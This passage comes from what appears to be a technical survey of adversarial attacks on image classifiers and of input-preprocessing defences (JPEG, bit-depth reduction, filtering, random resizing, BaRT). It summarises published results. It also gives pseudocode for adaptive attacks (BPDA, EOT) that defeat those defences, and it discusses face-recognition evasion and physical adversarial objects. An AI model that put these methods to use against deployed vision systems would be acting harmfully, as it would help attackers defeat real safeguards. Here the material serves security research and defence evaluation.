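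The targeted version therefore starts from an image $x_t$ of the target class. The attacker draws a straight line from the original $x_0$ to $x_t$ and searches for the point $P_0$ where the label becomes the target. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then adds small random vectors $\eta_i$ to $P_0$ and queries the label each time. With $z_i = 1$ if the label is still the target and $z_i = -1$ if it is not, the direction into the target region is roughly

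$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,\eta_i}{\big\|\sum_i z_i\,\eta_i\big\|_2}$$

Vectors along the boundary cancel out on average, and those across it add up. The attacker takes a short step in the direction ξ, draws a new line from there to the original image, and searches along it for the boundary again. This gives the next point, $P_1$.

In two dimensions, suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the target image is at (3, 3), and the target region is everything at a height of 1 or more. The first search ends at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the original. A step of length 1 into the region leads to (1, 2), and the line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.5, 1), which is 1.12 from the original. The next round reaches (0.25, 1), which is 1.03 away. The points approach (0, 1), the closest point of the target region to the original.

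Most of the queries go into estimating ξ. The untargeted version needs fewer because it starts close to the original, where the boundary is nearly flat and one estimate works for the whole distance. The targeted attacker has to move between two unrelated photographs, where the boundary can curve a lot, and so needs new estimates along the way. Restricting the random vectors to smooth, low-frequency patterns reduces the queries needed for each estimate, because there are fewer directions to explore.

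## Fixed input preprocessing: compression, quantisation and filtering

An operator can alter every image before the classifier receives it. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ the preprocessing step, the system outputs $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$ instead of $f(x)$. A fixed step always alters a given image in the same way, needs no change to the classifier and usually takes milliseconds. But a step strong enough to remove a perturbation may also remove detail that the classifier needs.

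### What the filters do to a perturbation

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue et al., 2017) recommended JPEG compression because it discards detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations usually consist of such detail. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and stores the colour channels at a lower resolution. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat one to very fine ones. Finally, it rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, and a lower quality setting enlarges all the steps.

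With a step of 40 for a fine pattern, the encoder rounds every strength between −20 and 20 to zero. If the perturbation raises a strength from 3 to 11, both values round to 0 and this part of the perturbation disappears. If it raises a strength from 15 to 23, the clean value rounds to 0 and the perturbed value to 40, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 40. The first case is much more common because most blocks of a photograph contain little fine detail. A perturbation made of coarse, smooth patterns survives more easily because their steps are small.

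Bit-depth reduction limits each colour value to fewer levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, spaced 255/7 or about 36.4 apart: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on. The method rounds each value to the nearest level. A value of 110 becomes 109, even if an attacker first shifts it by 8 in either direction. A value of 125 also becomes 109, but if the attacker raises it to 133, it becomes 146.

If the values are spread evenly over the range, a shift of 8 moves a value into the next level with probability 8/36.4, or 22 per cent. The table shows what happens to a perturbation that shifts every value by 8.

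| | Before reduction to 3 bits | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values that change | 100% | 22% |
| Size of each change | 8 | 36.4 |
| Average change | 8 | 8 |
| Root-mean-square change | 8 | 17.1 |

Quantisation makes the perturbation uneven and more than doubles its L2 length, but does not shrink it on average. If a margin depends linearly on the pixels, the perturbation still moves it as far on average, because the values that jump to another level do so in the direction the attacker chose. The randomness in which values jump has little effect in a large image, changing the total shift in the margin by about half a per cent when 150,528 values have equal influence.

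Real photographs have large areas of similar brightness, so the effect of rounding varies from image to image. Rounding removes the whole perturbation from a sky at 110, but in a sky at 125 it turns each of the attacker's increases of 8 into an increase of 36. It also shifts the clean image by up to 18 steps per value. When 3-bit reduction helps, the most likely reason is that a deep network responds differently to the same perturbation pattern on such a coarse image.

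Filtering replaces each value with a summary of its neighbourhood. A median filter with a 3-by-3 window takes the middle one of nine values. If these run from 100 to 108 and an attacker changes the 100 to 255, the median moves from 104 to 105. The filter therefore removes most of the isolated, extreme pixels that JSMA produces. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average. With weights of 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each of the four nearest neighbours and 1/16 for each corner, a chequerboard of +8 and −8 changes cancels. If the signs are random, the typical change falls from 8 to 3. But if an attacker raises all nine values by 8, the output of either filter also rises by 8.

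Total variation is, roughly, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. The row 100, 100, 100, 100 has a total variation of 0, and the row 108, 92, 108, 92 has one of 48. Total variation minimisation looks for an image that stays close to the input but has less variation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, randomly dropped half of the pixel values and solved

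$$\min_z\; \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $M$ is 1 for the values they kept and 0 for the others, and λ was 0.03. Flattening a ripple of 8 steps sacrifices little closeness and saves a lot of variation. An edge from 100 to 200 has a total variation of at least 100 whether it is sharp or gradual, so the method gains nothing by blurring it.

Guo and colleagues also tested image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches taken from a database of a million clean ones. The result therefore contains no pixels the attacker altered, but the attacker can still influence which patches the method selects.

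### Results against unaware attacks

Early tests of these filters reported accuracy under untargeted attacks that did not account for the filter. The largest comparison, *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), attacked a ResNet-v2 50 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and then filtered the attacked images. Its two gradient sign attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness steps.

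| Accuracy, % (untargeted attacks) | No attack | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | DeepFool | Iterated gradient sign | One-step gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
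| Median, 3 by 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| Total variation, weight 30 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 48.2 |

JPEG was also the fastest filter. It took at most 107 seconds for all the images, or about 2 milliseconds each. Median filtering took at least 14 times as long, and total variation denoising took at least 22 times as long.

Compression probably contributed little to the almost complete recovery from the Carlini and Wagner and DeepFool attacks. Das and colleagues report a relative L2 perturbation size of 0.0597 for the one-step attack, which moves nearly every value by 4 steps, and 0.0025 for Carlini and Wagner's. In proportion, Carlini and Wagner's attack moved a typical value by only about 0.17 steps. Rounding the image to whole pixel values, which has to happen before JPEG encoding, would remove most of that perturbation.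 This would explain why quality 100, which barely compresses, performed best. Carlini and Wagner's attack also ran with the confidence parameter κ at 0, so its images lay right at the class boundary.

Das and colleagues had already found in 2017 that DeepFool's success dropped most steeply at quality 100. They used the small CIFAR-10 images and a network with 82.9 per cent clean accuracy. They suspected that the lower resolution of the colour channels caused the drop, though rounding could also explain it. Stronger compression helped further up to a point, after which errors increased again, probably because the compression artefacts themselves caused misclassifications.

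Guo and colleagues tested much larger perturbations by scaling up those from the Carlini and Wagner attack. In their main comparisons, the average relative L2 size was 0.06, about 24 times the figure in the 2018 tests if both teams measured it the same way. Their ResNet-50 classified 76 per cent of clean images correctly. When total variation minimisation or quilting was applied to the input first, it classified 30 to 40 per cent of the attacked images correctly.

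Retraining the network on filtered images improved the results, and quilting then withstood 80 to 90 per cent of the attacks. However, the attacker had built the adversarial images using the original network, so they also had to transfer to the retrained one. When Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained weights but not the filter, accuracy was 31 to 48 per cent with total variation minimisation and 31 to 40 per cent with quilting, compared with 66.3 and 69.7 per cent on clean images. They describe JPEG at quality 75 and 3-bit reduction as weak defences in this setting, even though the attacker did not know about the filter.

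How much compression an image needs depends on the size of the perturbation. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compressed 1,000 attacked images until the compression error reached a set level. They give this level as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which converts to a typical error in brightness steps.

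| JPEG error in brightness steps | Accuracy, one-step attack, ε = 5 | Accuracy, iterated attack, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 1.6% |
| 7 (31 dB) | 36.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 (28 dB) | 50.2% | 22.9% |
| 14 (25 dB) | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| 18 (23 dB) | 37.9% | 39.3% |

Against the iterated attack, JPEG helped little until its compression error was about as large as the perturbation. Compression this strong also damages clean images, but Aydemir and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, so the net benefit is unknown. They favour JPEG2000, a newer format that uses wavelets and has no visible block edges. At equal error, it did better than JPEG in nine of 16 comparisons and worse in six. Its advantage was clearest at the smallest file sizes, where accuracy under the iterated attack was 51.1 per cent with JPEG2000 and 22.9 per cent with JPEG.

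### Attacking through the filter

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get past steps such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A filter that preserves the picture returns an image close to its input, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The gradient at an image $\hat x$ is then approximately

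$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. A targeted attack with an L-infinity budget could look like this:

```
x_adv = x
repeat up to K times:
    u = g(x_adv)                     # the real filter
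    if classifier(u) == target: stop
    d = gradient of L_target at u    # classifier only, filter left out
    x_adv = x_adv - step * sign(d)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

If raising the pixel value of 125 in the 3-bit example helps the target, an ordinary attack still does not change it, because the true slope of the pipeline is zero. BPDA raises it to 126, 127 and then 128, where the filtered value jumps from 109 to 146, and the next gradient reflects this jump. BPDA also raises a value of 110, but this has no effect because the value cannot reach the next level within a budget of 8.

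BPDA also works for a filter or network layer that is not close to the identity. The attacker approximates it with a smooth function when computing gradients, but must keep the real step in the forward calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward calculation as well made the attack much weaker or entirely ineffective. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

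Attackers do not need BPDA for some filters. A Gaussian filter is a weighted sum, so the attacker can compute its exact gradient. Guo and colleagues considered the median filter a weak remedy because an attacker can backpropagate through it too. For JPEG, Das and colleagues mention an alternative by Shin and Song, who replaced the rounding with a smooth function.

Knowing the quantisation levels can even help an attacker with an L2 budget. With 3 bits and evenly spread whole-number values, about 2.7 per cent of values are one brightness step from the next level in the desired direction. The filter turns a one-step change to any of these values into a jump of 36. If the margin is linear and all values have equal influence, changing only these values has the same effect as moving every value by one step without the filter, but the change has only about a sixth of the L2 length.

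Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist informed attackers, because both steps are random and hard to differentiate. But Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of these defences to 0 per cent on ImageNet, using BPDA for steps without useful gradients and EOT for random ones. They attacked 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The perturbation had an L2 size of 0.005 on their scale. If this is a root-mean-square figure, a typical pixel value changed by about 1.3 brightness steps. The filters returned none of the images to their true class, but the accuracy figure does not show how many were classified as the target.

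### JPEG and BaRT on newer networks

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) repeated the comparison on two convolutional networks and two transformers with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They tested JPEG at quality 50 and BaRT, a defence that applies randomly chosen transformations in a row (five in this test). All attacks were untargeted. The adaptive attacks combined BPDA with EOT and took 40 steps.

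| Accuracy, % | ResNet-v2 | Inception v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, no attack | 45.0 | 76.7 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| JPEG, unaware PGD | 41.3 | 37.6 | 19.1 | 35.5 |
| JPEG, adaptive PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JPEG, adaptive AutoAttack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BaRT, no attack | 50.8 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 68.8 |
| BaRT, unaware PGD | 23.3 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 31.2 |
| BaRT, adaptive PGD | 6.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
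| BaRT, adaptive AutoAttack | 0 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

Even when PGD did not account for JPEG compression, classifiers using this defence were much less accurate than the 2018 tests had suggested. At quality 75, a more realistic setting for everyday use, accuracy under this attack was below 9 per cent on every network except ResNet-v2. The adaptive attack removed JPEG's remaining benefit on all four networks.

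The figures in the ResNet-v2 column may be unreliable. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, JPEG at quality 50 reduced that network's clean accuracy to 45.0 per cent, whereas Das and colleagues measured 72.3 per cent at the same quality on a ResNet-v2 with 50 layers. In another of Guesmi and Shafique's tests, their ResNet-v2 kept 62.4 per cent accuracy under an L2 attack designed without knowledge of the defence. This is higher than its accuracy without an attack, so the clean and attacked figures may not refer to the same images. Many of the percentages are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images. If a network classified none of the 189 correctly, its true accuracy could still be 1 or 1.5 per cent, but that is too low for the defence to be useful.

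BaRT's remaining accuracy is probably an overestimate, because the attack averaged only five random draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique report much higher accuracy for their own defence, a set of small trained filters, but raising the number of draws from five to 20 lowered its accuracy on ViT-B/16 from 57.6 to 38.6 per cent.

### Losing the target class without regaining the true one

One can plausibly argue that preprocessing harms targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. In the earlier example of three classes along a line, A ends at 1, C begins at 2 and B lies between them. An untargeted attack moves an image of class A from 0.9 to 1.05, and a targeted attack aimed at C moves it to 2.05. If a filter shifts both images back by 0.1, the first returns to A and the second falls into B. Both attacks fail, but only the first image is classified correctly again. To correct the second, the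 filter would have to undo nearly the whole perturbation.

The argument relies on the attacker stopping just inside the target region. A minimum-perturbation attack with κ at 0 does this, but an attack with a fixed budget usually goes further. A budget of 8/255 is more than even the hardest ImageNet targets require, so the attacker can use the rest to move deeper into the target region. The filter then has to shift the image much further to move it out of the target class.

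The tests by Das, Guo, Aydemir, Guesmi and their colleagues do not show how preprocessing affects an attack's success at reaching a target class, because they all used untargeted attacks. The closest evidence from classifiers is the result for the purifier NRP in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but those attacks also had to transfer between models, so the result does not isolate the purifier's effect.

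*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) compared untargeted and targeted attacks under fixed JPEG compression and Gaussian blur. The models it tested take a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates of a click, so they are not classifiers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands on an element the attacker chose. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the attacker did not know about the filters.

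| Attack success, % | No filter, OS-Atlas model | No filter, UGround model | With JPEG or blur, range over both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 75.07 | 72.93 | 13.09–20.92 |
| Targeted | 44.86 | 62.67 | 2.25–4.55 |

Targeted success fell to about a tenth of its original level or less, while untargeted success fell to between a sixth and a third. This agrees with the argument, but part of the difference comes from how errors count towards each goal. The filters reduced accuracy on clean screenshots by up to 4.95 points. If a filter makes the model miss the correct element, the error counts as a success for the untargeted attack. The targeted attack succeeds only if the click lands on the attacker's chosen element, which a stray click rarely does.

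For classifiers, the claim that fixed filters weaken targeted attacks more than untargeted ones is therefore plausible but poorly tested. Testing it would require recording separately how often the classifier assigns the same attacked images to the target class, the true class and any other class, and repeating this with several values of κ.

### When the attacker does not know the pipeline

Hiding the choice of filter from attackers may add little security. When Guo and colleagues criticise other defences, they cite Kerckhoffs's principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works and lacks only the key. The closest thing to a key in a fixed JPEG filter is its quality setting, which has only about 100 possible values, or less than 7 bits. An attacker can also optimise one image for several of these values at once,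 as Shin and Song did in their JPEG attack, though Das and colleagues call those results preliminary.

An attacker who can query the deployed system has less need to guess how it preprocesses images, because query-based attacks treat the filter and the classifier as a single unknown function. Coarse rounding can hide the tiny trial changes used to estimate a gradient, but the attacker can make these changes larger.

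Keeping a defence secret helps more when the attacker cannot query the system. Das and colleagues entered a defence that combined three JPEG quality levels in the 2017 NIPS contest, where attackers had to build images for unknown defences. It came 16th out of more than 100 entries. This ranking reflects the difficulty of transferring attacks between models as well as the effect of JPEG.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the exact recognition model and hid only the preprocessing. A face recognition system first finds the face, crops the picture around it and resizes the crop. They tested seven face detectors and four resizing methods on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The attacks aimed to stop the system from matching a person, so they were untargeted in the sense used here.

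Attacks succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time when the attacker guessed the right face detector. With a wrong guess, success fell to as little as 22 per cent, though it barely fell if the guessed and actual detectors cropped faces in a similar way. The resizing method made almost no difference. Even with the right detector, the perturbation could slightly shift the face region found when the system ran detection again, which weakened two of the three attacks.

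Croft and colleagues then optimised each image over five crops and four resizing methods at once. Against the OpenCV detector, which had been the hardest target for attacks built with the MTCNN detector, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent for one attack, from 69 to 89 for another and from 84 to 90 for the third. Success with the original detector did not fall. The attacker chose these options from the same software library that supplied the detectors under test, so the result shows how well an attack can cover a known list of options, but is weaker evidence about an unpublished preprocessing step.

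JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and mild blurring leave each facial feature where it was, whereas changing the detector changes the crop, which moves and rescales every feature. In this respect, these preprocessing steps are more like a change of resizing method. Keeping them secret may therefore protect less than the detector results suggest, although strong compression removes more detail than any of the resizing methods did.

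## Random input preprocessing

An attacker who knows a fixed filter can compute the classifier's exact input. An operator can prevent this by drawing a new transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$ for each image $x$, so that the system outputs $f(t(x))$. Even an attacker who knows $T$ and every weight of $f$ does not know which $t$ the system will draw.

### Resizing, crops, noise and chains

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of unmodified ImageNet networks. The first resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. The second places the result at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image with side $r$ fits into the frame in $(331-r+1)^2$ positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The two steps need no retraining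 and add almost no computation.

A random crop keeps a randomly chosen part of the image and enlarges it to the network's input size. Added noise shifts each pixel value by a small random amount, usually drawn from a normal distribution.

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) chains many such steps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirls, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among BaRT's groups of transformations. For each image, BaRT randomly picks the transformations, their order and their strengths. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the number of ordered chains of $k$ transformations out of $n$ as $n!/(n-k)!$. For chains of five out of 25 transformations, that is 6,375,600, not counting the random strengths.

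### Why a perturbation misses on another pixel grid

Suppose a network's first layer takes a row of pixels in pairs and subtracts the second value from the first. The perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 adds 16 to each difference. If the operator pads the row with one zero on the left, the pairs become (0, +8) and (−8, +8), and the perturbation changes the differences by −8 and −16, the opposite direction from what the attacker intended. The outline of a cat spans dozens of pixels, so the same one-pixel shift hardly affects the features the network extracts from it.

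Resizing has a similar effect. Stretching the same four values to five by linear interpolation gives +8, −4, 0, +4, −8. The fine pattern weakens in the middle, while a smooth area of the photograph stays as it was.

Xie and colleagues tested padding and resizing by a single pixel. They enlarged images to 330 pixels a side and padded them to 331, which allows four positions for the image within the frame. When Carlini and Wagner's attack was optimised for three of the positions, Inception v3 was still 70.2 per cent accurate at the fourth. Resizing the images from 330 to 331 pixels instead gave 97.8 per cent accuracy. In a separate test of the same attack, randomly changing the brightness, which moves no pixels, gave only 34.5 per cent.

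Noise also leaves the pixel grid unchanged, and it has little effect on a finished adversarial image. If the margin depends linearly on $n$ values with equal influence, a perturbation of ε in every value moves it in proportion to $n\varepsilon$. Independent noise with standard deviation σ mostly cancels out and moves the margin in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. For 150,528 values, a perturbation of eight brightness steps therefore moves the margin about 3,100 times as far as noise with a standard deviation of one step. Such noise can push an image out of the target class if the image lies right on the boundary, but not if it lies well inside.

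### The original results

Xie and colleagues used 5,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly. With random resizing and padding, Inception v3 still classified 97.3 per cent of the unattacked images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under untargeted attacks. The last two columns are for attackers who knew about the randomisation but optimised their attacks for a fixed set of patterns. The final column is based on 500 images.

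| Accuracy of Inception v3, % (untargeted) | No randomisation | Unaware attack | Attack on 1 pattern | Attack on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign, ε = 2/255 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| One-step gradient sign, ε = 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

In the 2017 NIPS contest, Xie and colleagues came second among 107 teams. Their entry added the random preprocessing steps to an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image. It scored 0.924, against 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

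Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent on the 21 patterns it had used, so one small change to an image could defeat many patterns at once. Xie and colleagues nevertheless considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker does not have to go through all the patterns. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which minimises the average loss over the whole distribution:

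$$J(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L_{\text{target}}(t(x'))\big]$$

With finitely many patterns, $J$ is a weighted sum of losses, and the weights do not depend on the image. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_{x'} J(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} L_{\text{target}}(t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'} L_{\text{target}}(t_j(x'))$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are random draws. The average of $m$ draws is correct on average for any $m$, in the same way that a poll of a thousand people can estimate the opinion of millions.

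For example, suppose an image has two pixels and there are two equally likely transformations. The target's score has slopes of 4 and 5 for the two pixels under the first transformation, and 2 and −5 under the second. An attacker who considers only the first transformation raises both pixels by one unit, which adds 9 to the score under the first transformation but subtracts 3 under the second. The average slopes are 3 and 0, so an attacker using EOT raises only the first pixel, which adds 4 under the first transformation and 2 under the second.

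In a targeted attack with an L-infinity budget, EOT adds one inner loop to projected gradient descent:

```
x_adv = x
repeat K times:
    g = 0
    repeat m times:
        t = new random transformation
        g = g + gradient of L_target(t(x_adv)) at x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv - step * sign(g / m)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
test x_adv on fresh random transformations
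```

With $K$ steps and $m$ random draws per step, the attack takes $K \times m$ forward passes and as many backward passes. For 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step, that is 30,000 of each per image, although the draws within a step can run in parallel. The attacker uses BPDA for any transformation that has no useful gradient.

EOT averages losses, while the ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. The difference matters when the attack fails under some patterns. If the target class has a probability of 0.9 under half of the patterns and 0.001 under the other half, the average loss is 3.51, but the loss of the average probability is only 0.80. The higher loss keeps the attack optimizing for the patterns where it still fails.

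### Printed photographs and a plastic turtle

The method came from work on making adversarial images survive changes in camera viewpoint, not from work on defences. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that some adversarial images still worked when printed and photographed, but only when the camera was nearly head-on and the attack had no chosen target class. Other researchers found that changing the angle or distance usually destroyed the effect. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues treated the camera's viewpoint as a random transformation and optimised over it.

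"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested targeted attacks on 2D images under random scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, brightness changes and added noise. It attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class, and tested each result under 1,000 new random combinations of these changes. For 3D objects, it optimised the surface colours of ten computer models for 20 target classes each and rendered every result in 100 random poses. A printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso were also photographed 100 times each.

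| Share of views, % | Target class | True class | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 96.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rendered objects | 83.4 | 1.1 | 15.5 |
| Printed turtle | 82 | 2 | 16 |
| Printed baseball | 59 | 10 | 31 |

When the classifier did not output the target class, it rarely output the true class either. The turtle's next most common labels were revolver and holster, which suggests that EOT had moved the object into a group of related classes. A random transformation that prevents the exact target label may therefore do little to restore the correct one.

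These attacks penalised visible colour differences instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. They also note that no adversarial image would still work after a step that replaces every pixel with a random value, though that step would also remove all the information needed for classification.

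### EOT against random resizing and padding

In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to random resizing and padding, with a budget of about 8/255 and randomly chosen targets. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws. The attack had a 100 per cent success rate and reduced accuracy to zero. The strongest attack tested by Xie and colleagues had used a larger budget and left accuracy at 32.8 per cent. Athalye and colleagues think that the attack on 21 patterns overfitted to them, whereas EOT draws new patterns at every step. They also used EOT to defeat random cropping.

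Attackers did not even need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated several earlier attacks with only one random draw per step. Against random resizing and padding, 200 such steps caused an error on every image, whereas the earlier EOT attack had used 30,000 gradient computations. These attacks were untargeted, but Gao and colleagues also tested a targeted attack on a defence that randomly rotates each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations in total, the targeted success rate was 99.0 per cent, whether the attack used ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each.

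Random resizing appears to work better against adversarial images built on other networks, though the adversarially trained network used with it may be the reason. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured untargeted success rates of 8.0 to 50.1 per cent against random resizing, depending on the surrogate and the method, with a budget of 16/255. The same attacks succeeded 9.4 to 56.0 per cent of the time on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 without random resizing. If the defence they tested was the contest entry, which used that kind of network, the random steps lowered success by at most about six percentage points and sometimes not at all.

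### Whether more randomness helps

More randomness makes each gradient less reliable. Averaging over several random draws reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then has the right sign 58 per cent of the time, an average of 25 draws 84 per cent, and an average of 100 draws 98 per cent.

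The attack still makes progress with one draw per step. Over 40 steps, the pixel moves about 6.3 steps in the right direction on average, with a random error of about 6.2 steps. If the attacker takes 400 steps of a tenth the size, the average movement is the same, but the error falls to about 2 of the original steps. Many small steps can therefore replace EOT, as long as the randomness is moderate.

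BaRT's creators reported that their defence, which randomly transforms input images, was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training, according to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022). Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where it had 88.1 per cent clean accuracy. The original type of attack, which used small networks to approximate the transformations' gradients, reduced accuracy to 52.3 per cent at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.2 per cent. The small networks could not imitate a crop because they could move information by fewer than 11 pixels.

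Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own random defence, using only transformations with exact gradients. On Imagenette, ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy from 89.0 to 70.8 per cent, and AutoAttack combined with EOT reduced it only to 85.5 per cent. An attack with a better loss and optimiser reduced it to 6.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the same attack reduced accuracy to 29.9 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for ordinary EOT. All these attacks were untargeted. The Imagenette result shows that a noisy gradient can make a defence look much stronger than it is, even when the tester uses an adaptive attack.

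*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) is more favourable to BaRT, calling it one of the few defences that still resist tailored attacks. It cites 29 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under such an attack. This is real resistance, but it is hard to consider it adequate protection when about seven images in ten are still misclassified.

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Heavy randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on clean images, so the operator has to train it on transformed images until the transformation has little effect on its output. If the transformation has no effect at all on the output, it provides no defence.

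They illustrate this with two classes whose inputs are single numbers, normally distributed with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold to match. The table gives the results of their formulas for a perturbation of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

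| | Clean accuracy, % | Correct answers that survive the attack, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random shift helps but each step that restores clean accuracy removes some of that benefit. They prove that this trade-off is strict in their setting, and found in experiments that training networks on transformed images also made them less robust. In the last column, the random shift even lowers the share of all images that the classifier gets right under attack, because it causes more ordinary mistakes than it prevents through resisting attacks.

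*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out that randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. If an attacked image reaches the target class in 10 per cent of draws, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 per cent. A single success is enough to get through a door with face recognition. The paper advises defenders to avoid randomness where possible and to test a deterministic version of any random defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.

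*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the only fair way to judge a random defence is by the classifier's average output over many random draws. With one draw, or the usual 10 to 30, a tester may count a chance result as a successful attack. Averaging over many draws prevents this error but multiplies the computation needed for each classification.

### Twelve settings in GateDrain

The most recent test covers fixed and random preprocessing together. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a small on-device image classifier that sends an image to a larger model in the cloud when it is not confident enough. The attack targeted the classifier's confidence rather than a particular class, narrowing the gap between the two highest probabilities until the device sent the image to the cloud. This can overload the cloud service.

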